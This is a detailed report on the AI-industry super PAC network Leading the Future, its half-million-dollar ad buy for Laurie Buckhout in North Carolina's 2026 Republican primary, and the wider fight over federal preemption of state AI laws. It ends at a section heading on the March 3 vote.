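# Leading the Future's Advertising in the 2026 Congressional Primaries

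## Super PACs, congressional primaries and the dispute over state AI laws

In February 2026 American Mission, a political committee with money from AI investors and executives, bought about half a million dollars of advertisements supporting Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary for North Carolina's 1st Congressional District. Buckhout, a former Defense Department official, hoped to challenge the Democratic incumbent. American Mission belongs to a network called Leading the Future. Fox News (2026) described the purchase as the network's first major campaign spending and listed among the network's donors Greg Brockman, president of the ChatGPT maker OpenAI, and Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

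The network wants one national AI law instead of separate state laws, and only Congress can pass one. U.S. election law lets a group like this spend unlimited amounts on congressional elections, as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates' campaigns.

### How a super PAC works

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It makes independent expenditures, which are uncoordinated payments for messages, usually advertisements, that urge voters to elect or defeat a candidate. It reports them to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects federal campaign finance reports and enforces campaign finance law.

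Two court rulings in early 2010 made these committees possible. Until then, federal law barred corporations and unions from using their general funds to advertise for or against federal candidates. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, made a film about Hillary Clinton during her 2008 presidential campaign and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it on demand. It sued because it feared the ban covered the film. The Supreme Court struck down the ban itself, not just its application to the film. As the FEC summarizes the opinion, the majority accepted that the government may limit contributions to candidates, since a contribution can buy a promise, but held that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption." It also rejected the older argument that great corporate wealth distorts elections. Five of the nine justices joined that part of the ruling,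 according to USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition*, while eight upheld the rules requiring advertisers to identify themselves and report their spending.

That settled how much a group could spend, but not how much a single donor could give it. SpeechNow.org, an association of people who wanted to pool their money for independent advertisements, was challenging a $5,000 cap on such contributions. Two months after Citizens United, the federal appeals court in Washington removed the cap. According to the FEC's account of the case, the court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to a group that only spends independently. A lower court had earlier refused to suspend the cap because it thought that "nominally independent" groups with close ties to the parties could become conduits for corruption by selling access. The legal case for super PACs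 therefore depends a good deal on whether they are really independent.

An individual may give a candidate's campaign up to $3,500 per election in 2025–2026, with the primary and the general election counted separately, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits*. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* puts American Mission's spending for Buckhout in the primary at $509,067. Her campaign would have needed 146 donors giving the legal maximum to match that amount.

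| | Most an individual may give it | May it give money to federal candidates? | Are its donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign | $3,500 per election | Up to $2,000 per election to another candidate | Yes, above $200 |
| Ordinary PAC | $5,000 a year | Yes, up to $3,500 or $5,000 per election | Yes, above $200 |
| Super PAC | No limit | No | Yes, above $200 |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | No limit | No, if it is a corporation | Generally not |

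Super PACs may also take money from corporations and unions, which campaigns may not. A 501(c)(4), named for a paragraph of the tax code, is in principle a "social welfare" organization. It may lobby for legislation as its main activity, and the IRS, the federal tax agency, allows it some election work as long as that is not its main activity. Political donors value the privacy it offers. The public generally cannot learn who they are, as Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. If such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report names the nonprofit but not its donors. Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, a network that favors stronger AI safeguards, each have super PACs and an affiliated 501(c)(4).

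The legal definition of coordination is broad. In the FEC's terms, it covers anything a group does in cooperation or consultation with a candidate, the candidate's agents or a party, or at their request or suggestion. The test for an advertisement is narrower and has three parts: who paid, what the advertisement is about, and how the payer and the campaign dealt with each other. The FEC treats an advertisement as a contribution to the candidate only if it meets all three. Such a contribution would be a violation for a super PAC, because the FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs* allows it no contributions.

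In practice a campaign can tell a super PAC a great deal without talking to it. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, gives examples from that year's Senate race in Texas, where two Democratic candidates reportedly posted strategies on their own websites that friendly super PACs could follow. The two leading Republicans set up joint fundraising committees to split each donation between several recipients, including the super PACs that backed them, an arrangement that the FEC had made legal in 2024. (Petry writes for the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter rules, but the practices are in the open.)

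Under the FEC's *48-hour reports* rule, a committee whose independent expenditures on a race reach $10,000 must file a report within 48 hours after the advertisement goes out, and again for every further $10,000. According to the FEC's *24-hour reports* page, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours in the last 20 days before an election. For North Carolina's primary on March 3, 2026, the stricter rule began on February 12. Each report gives the vendor, the amount, the purpose and the candidate supported or opposed, and someone at the committee certifies under penalty of perjury that the spending was independent.

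These quick reports do not list donors. The committee names its donors in its regular reports, which may come out after the vote, and Petry describes groups that time their fundraising to exploit the delay.

Enforcement was weaker still in this election because the FEC lacked a quorum throughout the campaign. It needs four commissioners to act and has had fewer since the spring of 2025. Without a quorum, it cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, although the law stays in effect and a restored commission can enforce it later, Garrett (2025) wrote for the Congressional Research Service. The Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, and FEC staff can still accept and publish disclosure reports, as the Washington Examiner's *Most FEC work on pause without a quorum* noted. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that a Senate committee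 did not send two nominees to the full Senate until December 1, 2026, four weeks after the general election.

### Why outside money goes to primaries

Most House districts lean so far toward one party that its nominee is almost certain to win in November, so the primary, where voters choose that nominee, usually decides who goes to Congress. In February 2026, the Cook Political Report, which rates races, counted 36 competitive seats among the 435 in the House, of which 18 were toss-ups and the rest leaned toward one party. Lopez (2026), in *Only a fraction of House seats are competitive*, estimated that primaries would effectively decide more than 90 percent of races. Competitive seats were scarce partly because several states had redrawn their districts in the middle of the decade, after President Trump asked Texas to do so.

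In *What You Need to Know About Primaries*, Singer (2026) judged that the dominant party's primary would decide 74 of the 77 House districts in five states that voted in March. In 26 of those 74, the dominant party's candidate had no primary opponent. That leaves 48 seats where money could still have changed the result in the primary, compared with three that were competitive in November. Singer's employer, Unite America, campaigns for open primaries and has a reason to stress such figures, but Cook's separate ratings show a similar pattern.

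Few people vote in these contests. About 80 percent of eligible voters sit out midterm primaries, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *2022 Primary Turnout*. In North Carolina's March 2026 primary, 461,175 registered Republicans voted, just under 20 percent of all the registered Republicans in the state, along with 472,658 unaffiliated voters, who could choose either party's ballot. Those figures come from the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *2026 Primary Election Turnout*, and they allow a rough calculation. Spread evenly over the state's 14 districts, they give somewhere between 33,000 and 67,000 voters in a Republican primary, depending on which ballot the unaffiliated chose. American Mission's $509,067 comes to between $8 and $15 for each of them. (Districts differ, so this is only an order of magnitude.)

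Those voters also have less information to guide their choice. In November most people vote by party, and an advertisement has to work against that habit. In a primary all the candidates belong to the same party, and many hold nearly the same positions. A voter may simply choose the only candidate they have heard of, or the one they learn from television is the "real" conservative. The theory behind the spending is that advertising therefore moves more votes per dollar in a primary, though this does not establish how many votes the network's advertisements moved.

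Super PACs can also use primary spending to influence candidates in other races, even if their preferred candidate loses. A member of Congress from a safe district has more to fear from a well-financed primary opponent than from the general election. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology money in politics, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that a major aim of the AI super PACs was to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on regulation. If White is right, a race can be worth the money even when the winner will be a junior member with little influence on any bill.

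Buckhout's district fits the theory only in part. Don Davis, the Democrat who held it, had beaten her in 2024 with 49.5 percent of the vote. The legislature had since redrawn the district, changing it from one that gave Trump about 51 percent to one where the Republican would have won more than 55 percent, WHQR (2026) reported. The Republican nominee would start as the favorite but still have to unseat an incumbent. Later purchases fit the theory better. In April the network pledged $1.5 million for candidates who faced primary opponents in three reliably Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, according to Fox News.

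### State laws and the push for one national rule

By early 2026, Congress had passed no general law on AI, but several states had passed their own. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, though its legislature later delayed the start date to June 2026. Utah required businesses that same year to disclose in some settings that a customer was dealing with generative AI. In 2025, Texas banned AI systems built to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. California's law of September 2025 requires the companies that build the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which has a similar purpose, became law that December.

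Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop this through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have kept states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the clause. In the autumn House leaders looked for a way to add similar language to the annual defense bill, but gave up in December.

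President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, in which he directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money, and called for a draft of a national law. Because a president cannot cancel a state law by order, the draft mattered most in the long run, but only Congress could enact it. Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, described Trump as pushing for a federal framework that would override "cumbersome" state laws.

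Supporters of a single national rule first point to the cost of compliance. A company usually offers the same model in every state, so each new state law adds another set of definitions, thresholds and filing deadlines for one product, and a small company has fewer people to do that work. Leading the Future's network warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" in an early advertisement against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, Michigan Public reported. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for the network, later told Jenkins that it was very difficult to protect people and foster innovation "in piecemeal fashion."

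The burden on companies depends on the law. California's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which can afford lawyers to handle compliance. States also copy one another. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, pressed legislators to weaken the RAISE Act and bring it closer to California's law, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), and Leading the Future ended up supporting the final version. The complaint about cost is stronger against Colorado's law, which also covers ordinary businesses that use AI to hire or lend. Even when two states have similar rules, other states may adopt different ones, so companies have to plan for laws that legislators have not yet written.

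The other argument for a single rule is competition with China. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, told Fox News that a national framework would help the United States win "the race against China." The Trump administration has argued that state rules could hold back an industry it regards as a national security priority, according to KION, a California television station. Moffatt and Vlasto say they want protections, but a national law with real protections would also impose duties on American companies. Competition with China can therefore be a reason to oppose strict rules, or fifty versions of them, but not all rules. How strongly it counts against a given law depends on how much that law slows a company down. Asking a developer to publish a safety plan would probably slow it very little, while a rule that delayed a model's release for months would slow it much more.

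Opponents of preemption answer that there was nothing to replace the state laws. The clause the House passed in 2025 would have suspended them for a decade without setting any general federal standard for AI. Public First Action, the nonprofit in the rival network, "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards." In February 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, announced a $20 million gift to the group. Opponents worry partly that suspending state laws first would remove companies' reason to want a federal law and to accept some duties in exchange for it, since they would be content with no law at all. Congress had given little reason for optimism. As late as June 2026 Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Michigan Public that "there seems to be little energy being spent on actually writing those standards."

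The best reply is that this objection applies to preempting state laws without a federal standard to replace them, and Leading the Future says it wants a federal standard. Vlasto told CNBC that the network was not against state laws and sought a "broad, national, consistent framework." There is also a democratic argument for a national standard, because if Congress does nothing, California in effect writes the rules for a product that people use in every state, and voters elsewhere have no say in them. Trump made a related complaint in his order, that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders.

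The two sides are closer than their advertising suggests. Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, told CNBC that with a comprehensive federal approach "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order." They disagree about how strong the federal law must be before state laws give way, and whether it should be a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, as federal minimum wage law does, while a ceiling bars states from going further. A floor would not give companies the uniform rule they are asking for, because California could still add to it. A weak ceiling would leave people in California with less protection than they have now.

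Deadlock favors opponents of preemption, because if Congress passes nothing, state laws remain in force and legislatures can add more. Supporters have to pass a bill, which in the Senate usually takes 60 votes and therefore some from each party. After the 99–1 vote they were far short of that, and a network that wanted a different result had good reason to look for new members of Congress in both parties.

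## August 2025 to January 2026: the founding of Leading the Future

A group of technology investors and executives announced a super PAC called Leading the Future on August 25, 2025, nearly eight weeks after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to leave state AI laws alone. Supporters had already committed more than $100 million, according to the launch release, published by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). The release named Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity.

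The launch followed talks between Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane had helped launch Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. The founders chose a Republican strategist, Zac Moffatt, and a Democratic one, Josh Vlasto, to run the new group. Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory, had worked for more than half of the Republican leadership in Congress. Vlasto had advised Fairshake and had been press secretary to Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York.

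According to the release, the group's purpose was to keep the United States ahead in AI and oppose policies that would unduly slow the technology down. In a report carried by Newstalk ZB, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the super PAC a sign of desperation after the attempt to block state laws failed. The timing supports his view that this failure prompted the group's founding, but "desperation" is harder to accept, since the group collected $50 million from one firm and one married couple within three weeks.

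### OpenAI and its president's money

Headlines have sometimes called Leading the Future an OpenAI super PAC, but no public record shows a donation from the company. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which it filed with the FEC for 2025, lists $12.5 million from Greg Brockman and $12.5 million from Anna Brockman, both on September 12. OpenAI appears there only as Greg Brockman's employer, a detail that committees must request from individual donors. The Andreessen Horowitz money, by contrast, came from the firm. A16Z Capital Management gave $25 million on August 22, and the report attributes half of it to each of the two founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. (Anyone who adds up all three entries will count that $25 million twice.)

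OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, a statement of June 1, 2026, that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations."

That left out Lehane. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported later that month that Lehane had advised on creating the whole network, and that people in AI policy believed he had picked Vlasto to help lead it. When asked, neither organization denied the claim about Vlasto. OpenAI said that the group had consulted Lehane while it was getting started and that he had no current involvement. Transformer also obtained text messages from Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit, Build American AI. He wrote in May that four entities funded the project and "OpenAI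 is just one of them," and later that the "corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto.

Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" to mean the company's president, which would make the texts consistent with the denial about funding but leave open who influences the group's decisions. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has given money to Build American AI, because the nonprofit doesn't publish its donors.

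An OpenAI spokesperson added that the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI either. That can be true only of direct gifts, because Leading the Future gave the nonprofit $500,000 in October 2025, and about half of the money Leading the Future had received by then came from the Brockmans.

Transformer also cited a change in policy. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI endorsed a fairly strong AI safety bill in Illinois, which a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed, and Build American AI endorsed the same bill soon afterward. This could be a sign of OpenAI's influence, but the bill had already passed by the time Build American AI endorsed it, and a lobbying group has its own reasons to accept a law it can no longer stop. The evidence indicates that a senior OpenAI executive helped design the network and that OpenAI's president is one of its largest donors, but it doesn't show that the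 company funds or runs the network.

### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future took its strategy from Fairshake. Donors first pool more money than almost any congressional candidate can raise. The group announces the total before it has chosen most of its races, so that politicians hear about the fund while they are still deciding what to say on the issue. It then backs friendly candidates in both parties, so it has allies whichever party wins a majority, and attacks a few opponents hard enough that other politicians notice.

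Fairshake's 2024 campaign was a $130 million effort, according to the NBC News report copied in NBC News Clone's *'Slap in the face'*. Its best-known target was Katie Porter, a House Democrat running for the Senate in California. Television advertisements attacked Porter's character and falsely implied that she had recently taken campaign money from drug and oil companies, according to an account carried by Coinlive. None mentioned cryptocurrency. Porter, who had polled well at first, finished third in the primary with 15 percent of the vote.

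Coinlive credits the advertisements with a clear effect, but a single defeat can't establish that, and Porter was also running against a better-funded Democrat, Adam Schiff. Whether the advertisements caused her defeat may not have mattered much to the strategy. A person familiar with Fairshake said that the group wanted to do more than damage Porter and that its supporters cared little about her in particular. A defeat like Porter's can also warn other candidates, which Molly White took to be a major aim of the AI super PACs.

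Announcing a large fund has a similar effect and costs even less. When Moffatt and Vlasto published their finances in January 2026, they told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that candidates "who grasp the stakes can expect us to help elevate that message." By then they had named only two congressional races, supporting Chris Gober, a lawyer for Elon Musk who was running in Texas, and opposing Alex Bores in New York.

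Unlike its model, Leading the Future also planned to work in state elections. It began with operations in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

The method also might not transfer to AI. Few voters in 2024 had strong views on cryptocurrency, so a politician who gave way to the industry had little to fear from them. Brad Carson of Public First, a former Democratic congressman, told NOTUS that AI is a technology "that everyone has a view on," and that the industry couldn't count on a complacent public. Carson had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the weakness he identified is real. The threat of attack advertisements works best when a politician's safe response is to stay quiet, and a candidate whose voters are worried about AI may gain more from a public fight with its investors.

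### The White House objects

On October 24, 2025, NBC News reported, according to the text on NBC News Clone, that White House officials were angry about the new group, partly because it planned to help some Democrats. Democrats needed to gain only three seats to take control of the House. Leading the Future also hadn't consulted the officials before its launch, and one of its two leaders had worked for Schumer. An unnamed official said that any group run by "Schumer acolytes" would not have the president's blessing and that donors should "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world." Another person familiar with the White House's thinking called the effort "a slap in the face."

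The quarrel was about party loyalty and control of the House. The two sides largely agreed on AI policy, and in December Trump ordered his staff to draft the kind of national law the group wanted. Several donors were also Trump's allies. Gizmodo noted that the Brockmans gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC.

Despite the warning, Andreessen Horowitz, the largest donor, gave a second $25 million the following February. The White House's allies built an alternative. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

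Leading the Future's own spending favored Republicans. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's tracker, lists $18.8 million in support of Republican candidates by early December 2026, $10.6 million in support of Democrats, $8.2 million against a Democrat (Bores), and nothing against any Republican. The October warning may have contributed to this imbalance. But Republican leaders were also the main supporters of preemption, so the network could have reached a similar split even if it did not care how the president felt.

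### How the money moves

Donors mostly give to the lead committee, Leading the Future, which bought no campaign advertisements itself in 2025. It passes money to American Mission, which advertises in Republican races, and to Think Big, which advertises in Democratic ones. It sent each of them $5 million on December 15, 2025, another $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, and $10 million in the second quarter. It also supports Build American AI, and in early 2026 it gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee for state elections.

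Because the committees are divided by party, a Democratic voter who looks up who paid for an advertisement finds a committee that works only for Democrats. Donors can also choose which party's committee to fund. Lonsdale, a Trump supporter, gave $250,000 through his company to American Mission, and Conway, who had supported Kamala Harris in 2024, gave $500,000 to Think Big. The launch release had listed both men as supporters of Leading the Future, but neither appears among the lead committee's donors for 2025.

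White's tracker objects that passing money through several committees obscures where it came from. For the super PACs this is a nuisance more than a secret. American Mission's report names Leading the Future as its source, Leading the Future's report names the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz, and anyone willing to open two files can make the connection. (Who received the money at the other end became a separate dispute in May 2026, over payments to shell companies.)

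Build American AI, a nonprofit, can run "issue ads" that name a candidate and praise or criticize the candidate's record on AI. If the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat," the nonprofit generally has to report only its yearly total to the IRS, according to NOTUS. Separate rules cover broadcast ads that name a candidate shortly before an election. In 2025, Build American AI and Leading the Future ran a campaign for federal preemption, which Transformer put at $10 million. The lead committee's report shows only $500,000 going to the nonprofit that year and no spending of its own on such a campaign. Either other donors paid for most of the campaign, or it cost less than $10 million in 2025.

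### Pledges, receipts, cash and spending

Press reports have put the size of the network at $50 million, $75 million, $100 million, $125 million and $140 million. Most of these figures are accurate, but they measure different things. Pledges are promises that donors may fulfill later or not at all. Receipts are money that has arrived, cash on hand is what remains in the bank on a given day, and spending here means independent expenditures. A transfer from Leading the Future to Think Big counts as none of these for the network as a whole, because the money only moves between the network's own accounts.

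At the launch, the network announced more than $100 million in commitments. By that day, Leading the Future had received $25.1 million from Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity. It received the Brockmans' money in September. By the end of the year, its receipts had reached $50.3 million, including about $210,000 in bank interest.

In January 2026 the network said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million in cash. But in their filings, its three super PACs together reported only $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in cash, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

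Money held by Build American AI and by state committees could account for the missing $20 million in cash, but the larger gap is harder to explain this way. If the network had received $125 million and had $70 million left, it had spent $55 million in about four months. Its three super PACs together had paid out roughly $1.5 million, a third of it to Build American AI. The nonprofit would have had to spend most of the rest, several times the reported cost of its one large campaign. The $125 million more likely included pledges, though the network said it had "raised" that amount.

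Leading the Future (2026) reported another $25 million in contributions for the first quarter of 2026, all of it the February gift from Andreessen Horowitz, and $51.1 million in cash at the end of March. In April the network announced that it had raised more than $140 million to date. Some later accounts wrongly say that it received this sum at its launch in August 2025, eight months earlier, when the lead committee had received about a sixth of that amount.

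No comparable gift followed. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the lead committee had $31.5 million in cash at the end of June, after the $20 million in transfers. In early December, White's tracker still listed the committee's total receipts at $75.1 million, the amount reached in February.

| | Network's own figure | Received by its federal super PACs | Cash on hand | Independent expenditures to date |
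|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, August 25, 2025 | Over $100 million committed | $25.1 million | About $25 million | None |
| End of 2025 | $125 million raised, $70 million in cash | $50.9 million | $49.6 million | Under $0.5 million |
| End of March 2026 | Over $140 million raised (announced in April) | $75.9 million | $51.1 million (lead committee only) | – |
| Mid-2026 | – | $75.9 million | $31.5 million (lead committee only) | $24.7 million |
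| Early December 2026 | – | $75.9 million | – | $37.6 million |

The receipts in the table leave out interest and transfers within the network. White's December page gives a combined total of $80.8 million, but it seems to count one $5 million transfer to Think Big twice. Without the duplicate, the total is about $76 million. The rest of the announced $140 million went to the nonprofit or to state committees, or was never received. Build American AI's tax returns should eventually narrow the possibilities, but they won't name the donors.

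### Public First and Anthropic's donations

A Substack writer had earlier expected the AI industry to become roughly as politically dominant as the cryptocurrency industry "unless something changes." In late November 2025 Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, announced their own network, Public First, to counter the industry's $100 million, according to a summary from the Institute for Family Studies. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, danieleth wrote that they planned to spend between $50 million and $100 million on the 2026 elections, and took this to be the change the earlier forecast had allowed for. Leading the Future was also no longer the only technology group involved. KION noted that Meta had started a super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to fight state AI laws.

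Like Leading the Future, Public First has separate super PACs for Democratic races (Jobs and Democracy) and Republican races (Defending Our Values), as well as a bipartisan one. Leading the Future's donors give mainly to a super PAC, which must name them and which supports a nonprofit. But in Public First's network, the nonprofit collects most of the money and passes some of it to the super PACs, so the original donors can remain anonymous. That nonprofit, Public First Action, gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter of 2026.

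Its only publicly known large donor is Anthropic. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million on February 12, it said that besides limits on preemption, it hoped to advance transparency from the developers of the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. A second $20 million followed on July 21, bringing the total to $40 million. In announcing it, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at any level of government.

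The February announcement had not mentioned this restriction, and reporters assumed the gift was campaign money. Bloomberg Government's headline was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The restriction makes that headline wrong but has limited practical effect. Public First Action needs money for education and lobbying as well as for elections. If Anthropic pays for the lobbying, the group can put more of its unrestricted donations into campaigns. The group doesn't publish detailed accounts, so outsiders can't see which donations paid for what.

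Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally donated $1 million to the bipartisan super PAC, which raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees. These personal gifts carry no such restriction. Amodei's position is therefore similar to Brockman's, except that he gave less and his company also funds the network directly.

Critics suggest that Anthropic wants rules that would help its own business, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. Anthropic denies this and says the rules would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. They would, but a company that already does much of what a law requires gives up less than its competitors when the law passes.

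By June 30, 2026, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so if the total is right, about $60 million came from other donors, nearly all of whom the public can't identify. Their anonymity is awkward for a group that campaigns for transparency, and it makes the $80 million as hard to verify as Leading the Future's $140 million.

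The two networks differed less in their spending than in the amounts they said they had raised. By July 2026, White's tracker had recorded $24.7 million in independent expenditures by Leading the Future's super PACs and $20.8 million by Public First's.

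## February and March 2026: the advertisements for Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina

Republicans in the North Carolina legislature passed a new congressional map on October 21 and 22, 2025. They hoped it would unseat Don Davis, the Democrat who held the 1st District (Anderson, *Don Davis Tests His New Boundaries*, 2026). The redrawn district covers 23 whole counties in the northeast of the state and parts of two more, from Granville County in the west to the Outer Banks in the east and down the coast to Carteret County. Trump won the old district by 3 points in 2024 and would have won the new one by 12, according to Roll Call's *North Carolina Republicans battle headwinds in district redrawn in their favor* (2026). No Republican had held the seat since 1883.

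Forecasters still expected a competitive general election. At the time of the primary, two of the three ratings listed in Ballotpedia's *North Carolina's 1st Congressional District election, 2026 (March 3 Republican primary)* (2026) were "Lean Republican," and the third was "Tilt Republican," which indicates a smaller Republican advantage. Davis had no opponent in the Democratic primary, and five Republicans ran for the chance to face him.

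### The candidates

Laurie Buckhout spent 26 years in the Army, served in Iraq and retired as a colonel. She founded a consulting firm in Virginia that specialized in electronic warfare and cyberspace, sold it, and had lived in North Carolina for about five years by the time of the primary. In 2025 she worked on cyber policy for the Trump administration. Laurie Buckhout for Congress, her campaign's website, gives her title as acting assistant secretary of war for cyber policy, a Pentagon post. (Ballotpedia instead lists her as assistant national cyber director, which is a White House job.)

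She was also the Republican nominee in 2024. According to Ballotpedia's *Laurie Buckhout*, she won that year's primary with 53.5 percent of the vote against one opponent and then lost to Davis by 6,307 votes out of 376,324.

Buckhout's closest rival in 2026 was Asa Buck, who had been sheriff of Carteret County since 2006 and had lived there all his life. Bobby Hanig, a state senator from Currituck County, was known for sometimes breaking with his party over coastal issues such as ferry tolls and shrimp trawling. Eric Rouse, a Lenoir County commissioner, stayed in the race after the new map put his home in a neighboring district. Ashley-Nicole Russell, a family lawyer, had never run for office.

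All five candidates promised to support Trump's agenda, and none disagreed significantly with the others on policy, according to WHQR's *Laurie Buckhout wins GOP Congressional primary to set up rematch* (2026). Some copied the design of Trump's old campaign signs. Trump endorsed none of them. Because they had so little policy to argue about, Buck and Hanig presented themselves as the candidates with real ties to the district and Buckhout as a newcomer.

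### The purchase

Fox News broke the story in early February, the week before early voting began. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, Leading the Future's strategists, said in a statement to Fox News that it was critical to support "lawmakers who recognize the urgency of this moment" and who would pass a national framework for AI. They said the framework should help in the race with China and protect "kids, users and communities." They also promised more state and federal spending. In the statement as Fox News (2026) quoted it, they did not discuss Buckhout in particular or explain why they preferred her to a county sheriff who agreed with her on nearly everything.

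American Mission reported the expenditure to the FEC with the date February 11, one day before early voting opened. The amount was $509,067. Its stated purpose was "Media Production/Media Placement," as shown in a table of the committee's payments in Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026). That wording doesn't reveal whether the advertisements ran on television, on the radio or online, or how much of the money paid for airtime. (If the half million that Fox News reported was all for placement, about $9,000 remains for production. American Mission had paid $8,525 in December to produce advertising for another candidate, so this would be a normal price for something simple. But it is only a guess.)

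The money went to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, a Delaware company less than four months old whose address was a mail center in Reno, Nevada. American Mission used no other vendor for its independent expenditures, and it didn't itemize any payments that Summit Ridge made to others. Its filings therefore don't identify the people who made the Buckhout advertisements or the outlets that carried them. In May, Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter disclosure, asked the FEC to investigate this arrangement.

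NBC News called the advertisements "generic, biographical" and grouped them with those American Mission was running for Chris Gober in Texas. That description would hardly fit an advertisement about AI policy. Bryan Anderson, a reporter for the North Carolina news site The Assembly, described the themes of the advertising for Buckhout without separating her campaign's from that of outside groups. He listed her military service, her cyber policy work in the Trump administration, and Trump's support for her in the 2024 general election, but not AI. A voter who saw the American Mission advertisement probably learned that Buckhout was a veteran, but could not tell from it that the sponsor's interest was in AI law.

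Buckhout had also told voters little about her views on AI. Her campaign's stated priorities were lowering costs, securing the border, strengthening national defense and restoring accountability in government. Ballotpedia's summary of her platform adds gun rights. In a February interview with The Assembly, she spoke of relieving working families of "government overreach." That could loosely include state AI laws, but the quoted remark didn't mention AI. Neither WHQR nor The Assembly reported any position of hers on AI regulation or preemption in their accounts of the primary.

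The network could have had private reasons to think she agreed with it. Candidates and their supporters talk, and someone who ran a cyber firm and then worked on cyber policy for Trump was likely to sympathize with a national framework that Trump also wanted. But her opponents probably sympathized with it too, since all five followed the president closely. The network probably wanted a well-placed candidate to arrive in Washington knowing who had helped her. The purchase doesn't look like an attempt to keep an opponent of preemption out of Congress, because there's no sign that one was running.

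### "First major campaign spending"

The network's filings show major campaign spending before this purchase, which Fox News described as the network's first. On December 10, 2025, Think Big, its super PAC for Democratic races, reported spending $118,350 on advertising against Alex Bores in New York. American Mission reported $235,000 for Gober two days later.

By the end of January, the network had spent about $711,000 against Bores and $748,000 for Gober, according to a log that Transformer compiled from FEC reports. Each sum was more than the network would spend on its campaign for Buckhout. It spent another $427,000 against Bores in the first week of February. The network had reported nearly $1.9 million in spending before it reported any for Buckhout, and the advertisements for her raised that total by 27 percent.

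The description is accurate in a narrow sense. At $509,067, this was the largest single payment the network had reported so far, above the $354,025 it had paid for Gober on January 20. It remained the largest for two days, until Think Big reported four payments of $555,568 each for two candidates in Illinois on February 13.

The network began advertising in congressional primaries in December 2025, two months before the purchase that Fox News treated as the start. Buckhout was the third candidate it advertised for or against.

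### The vote on March 3

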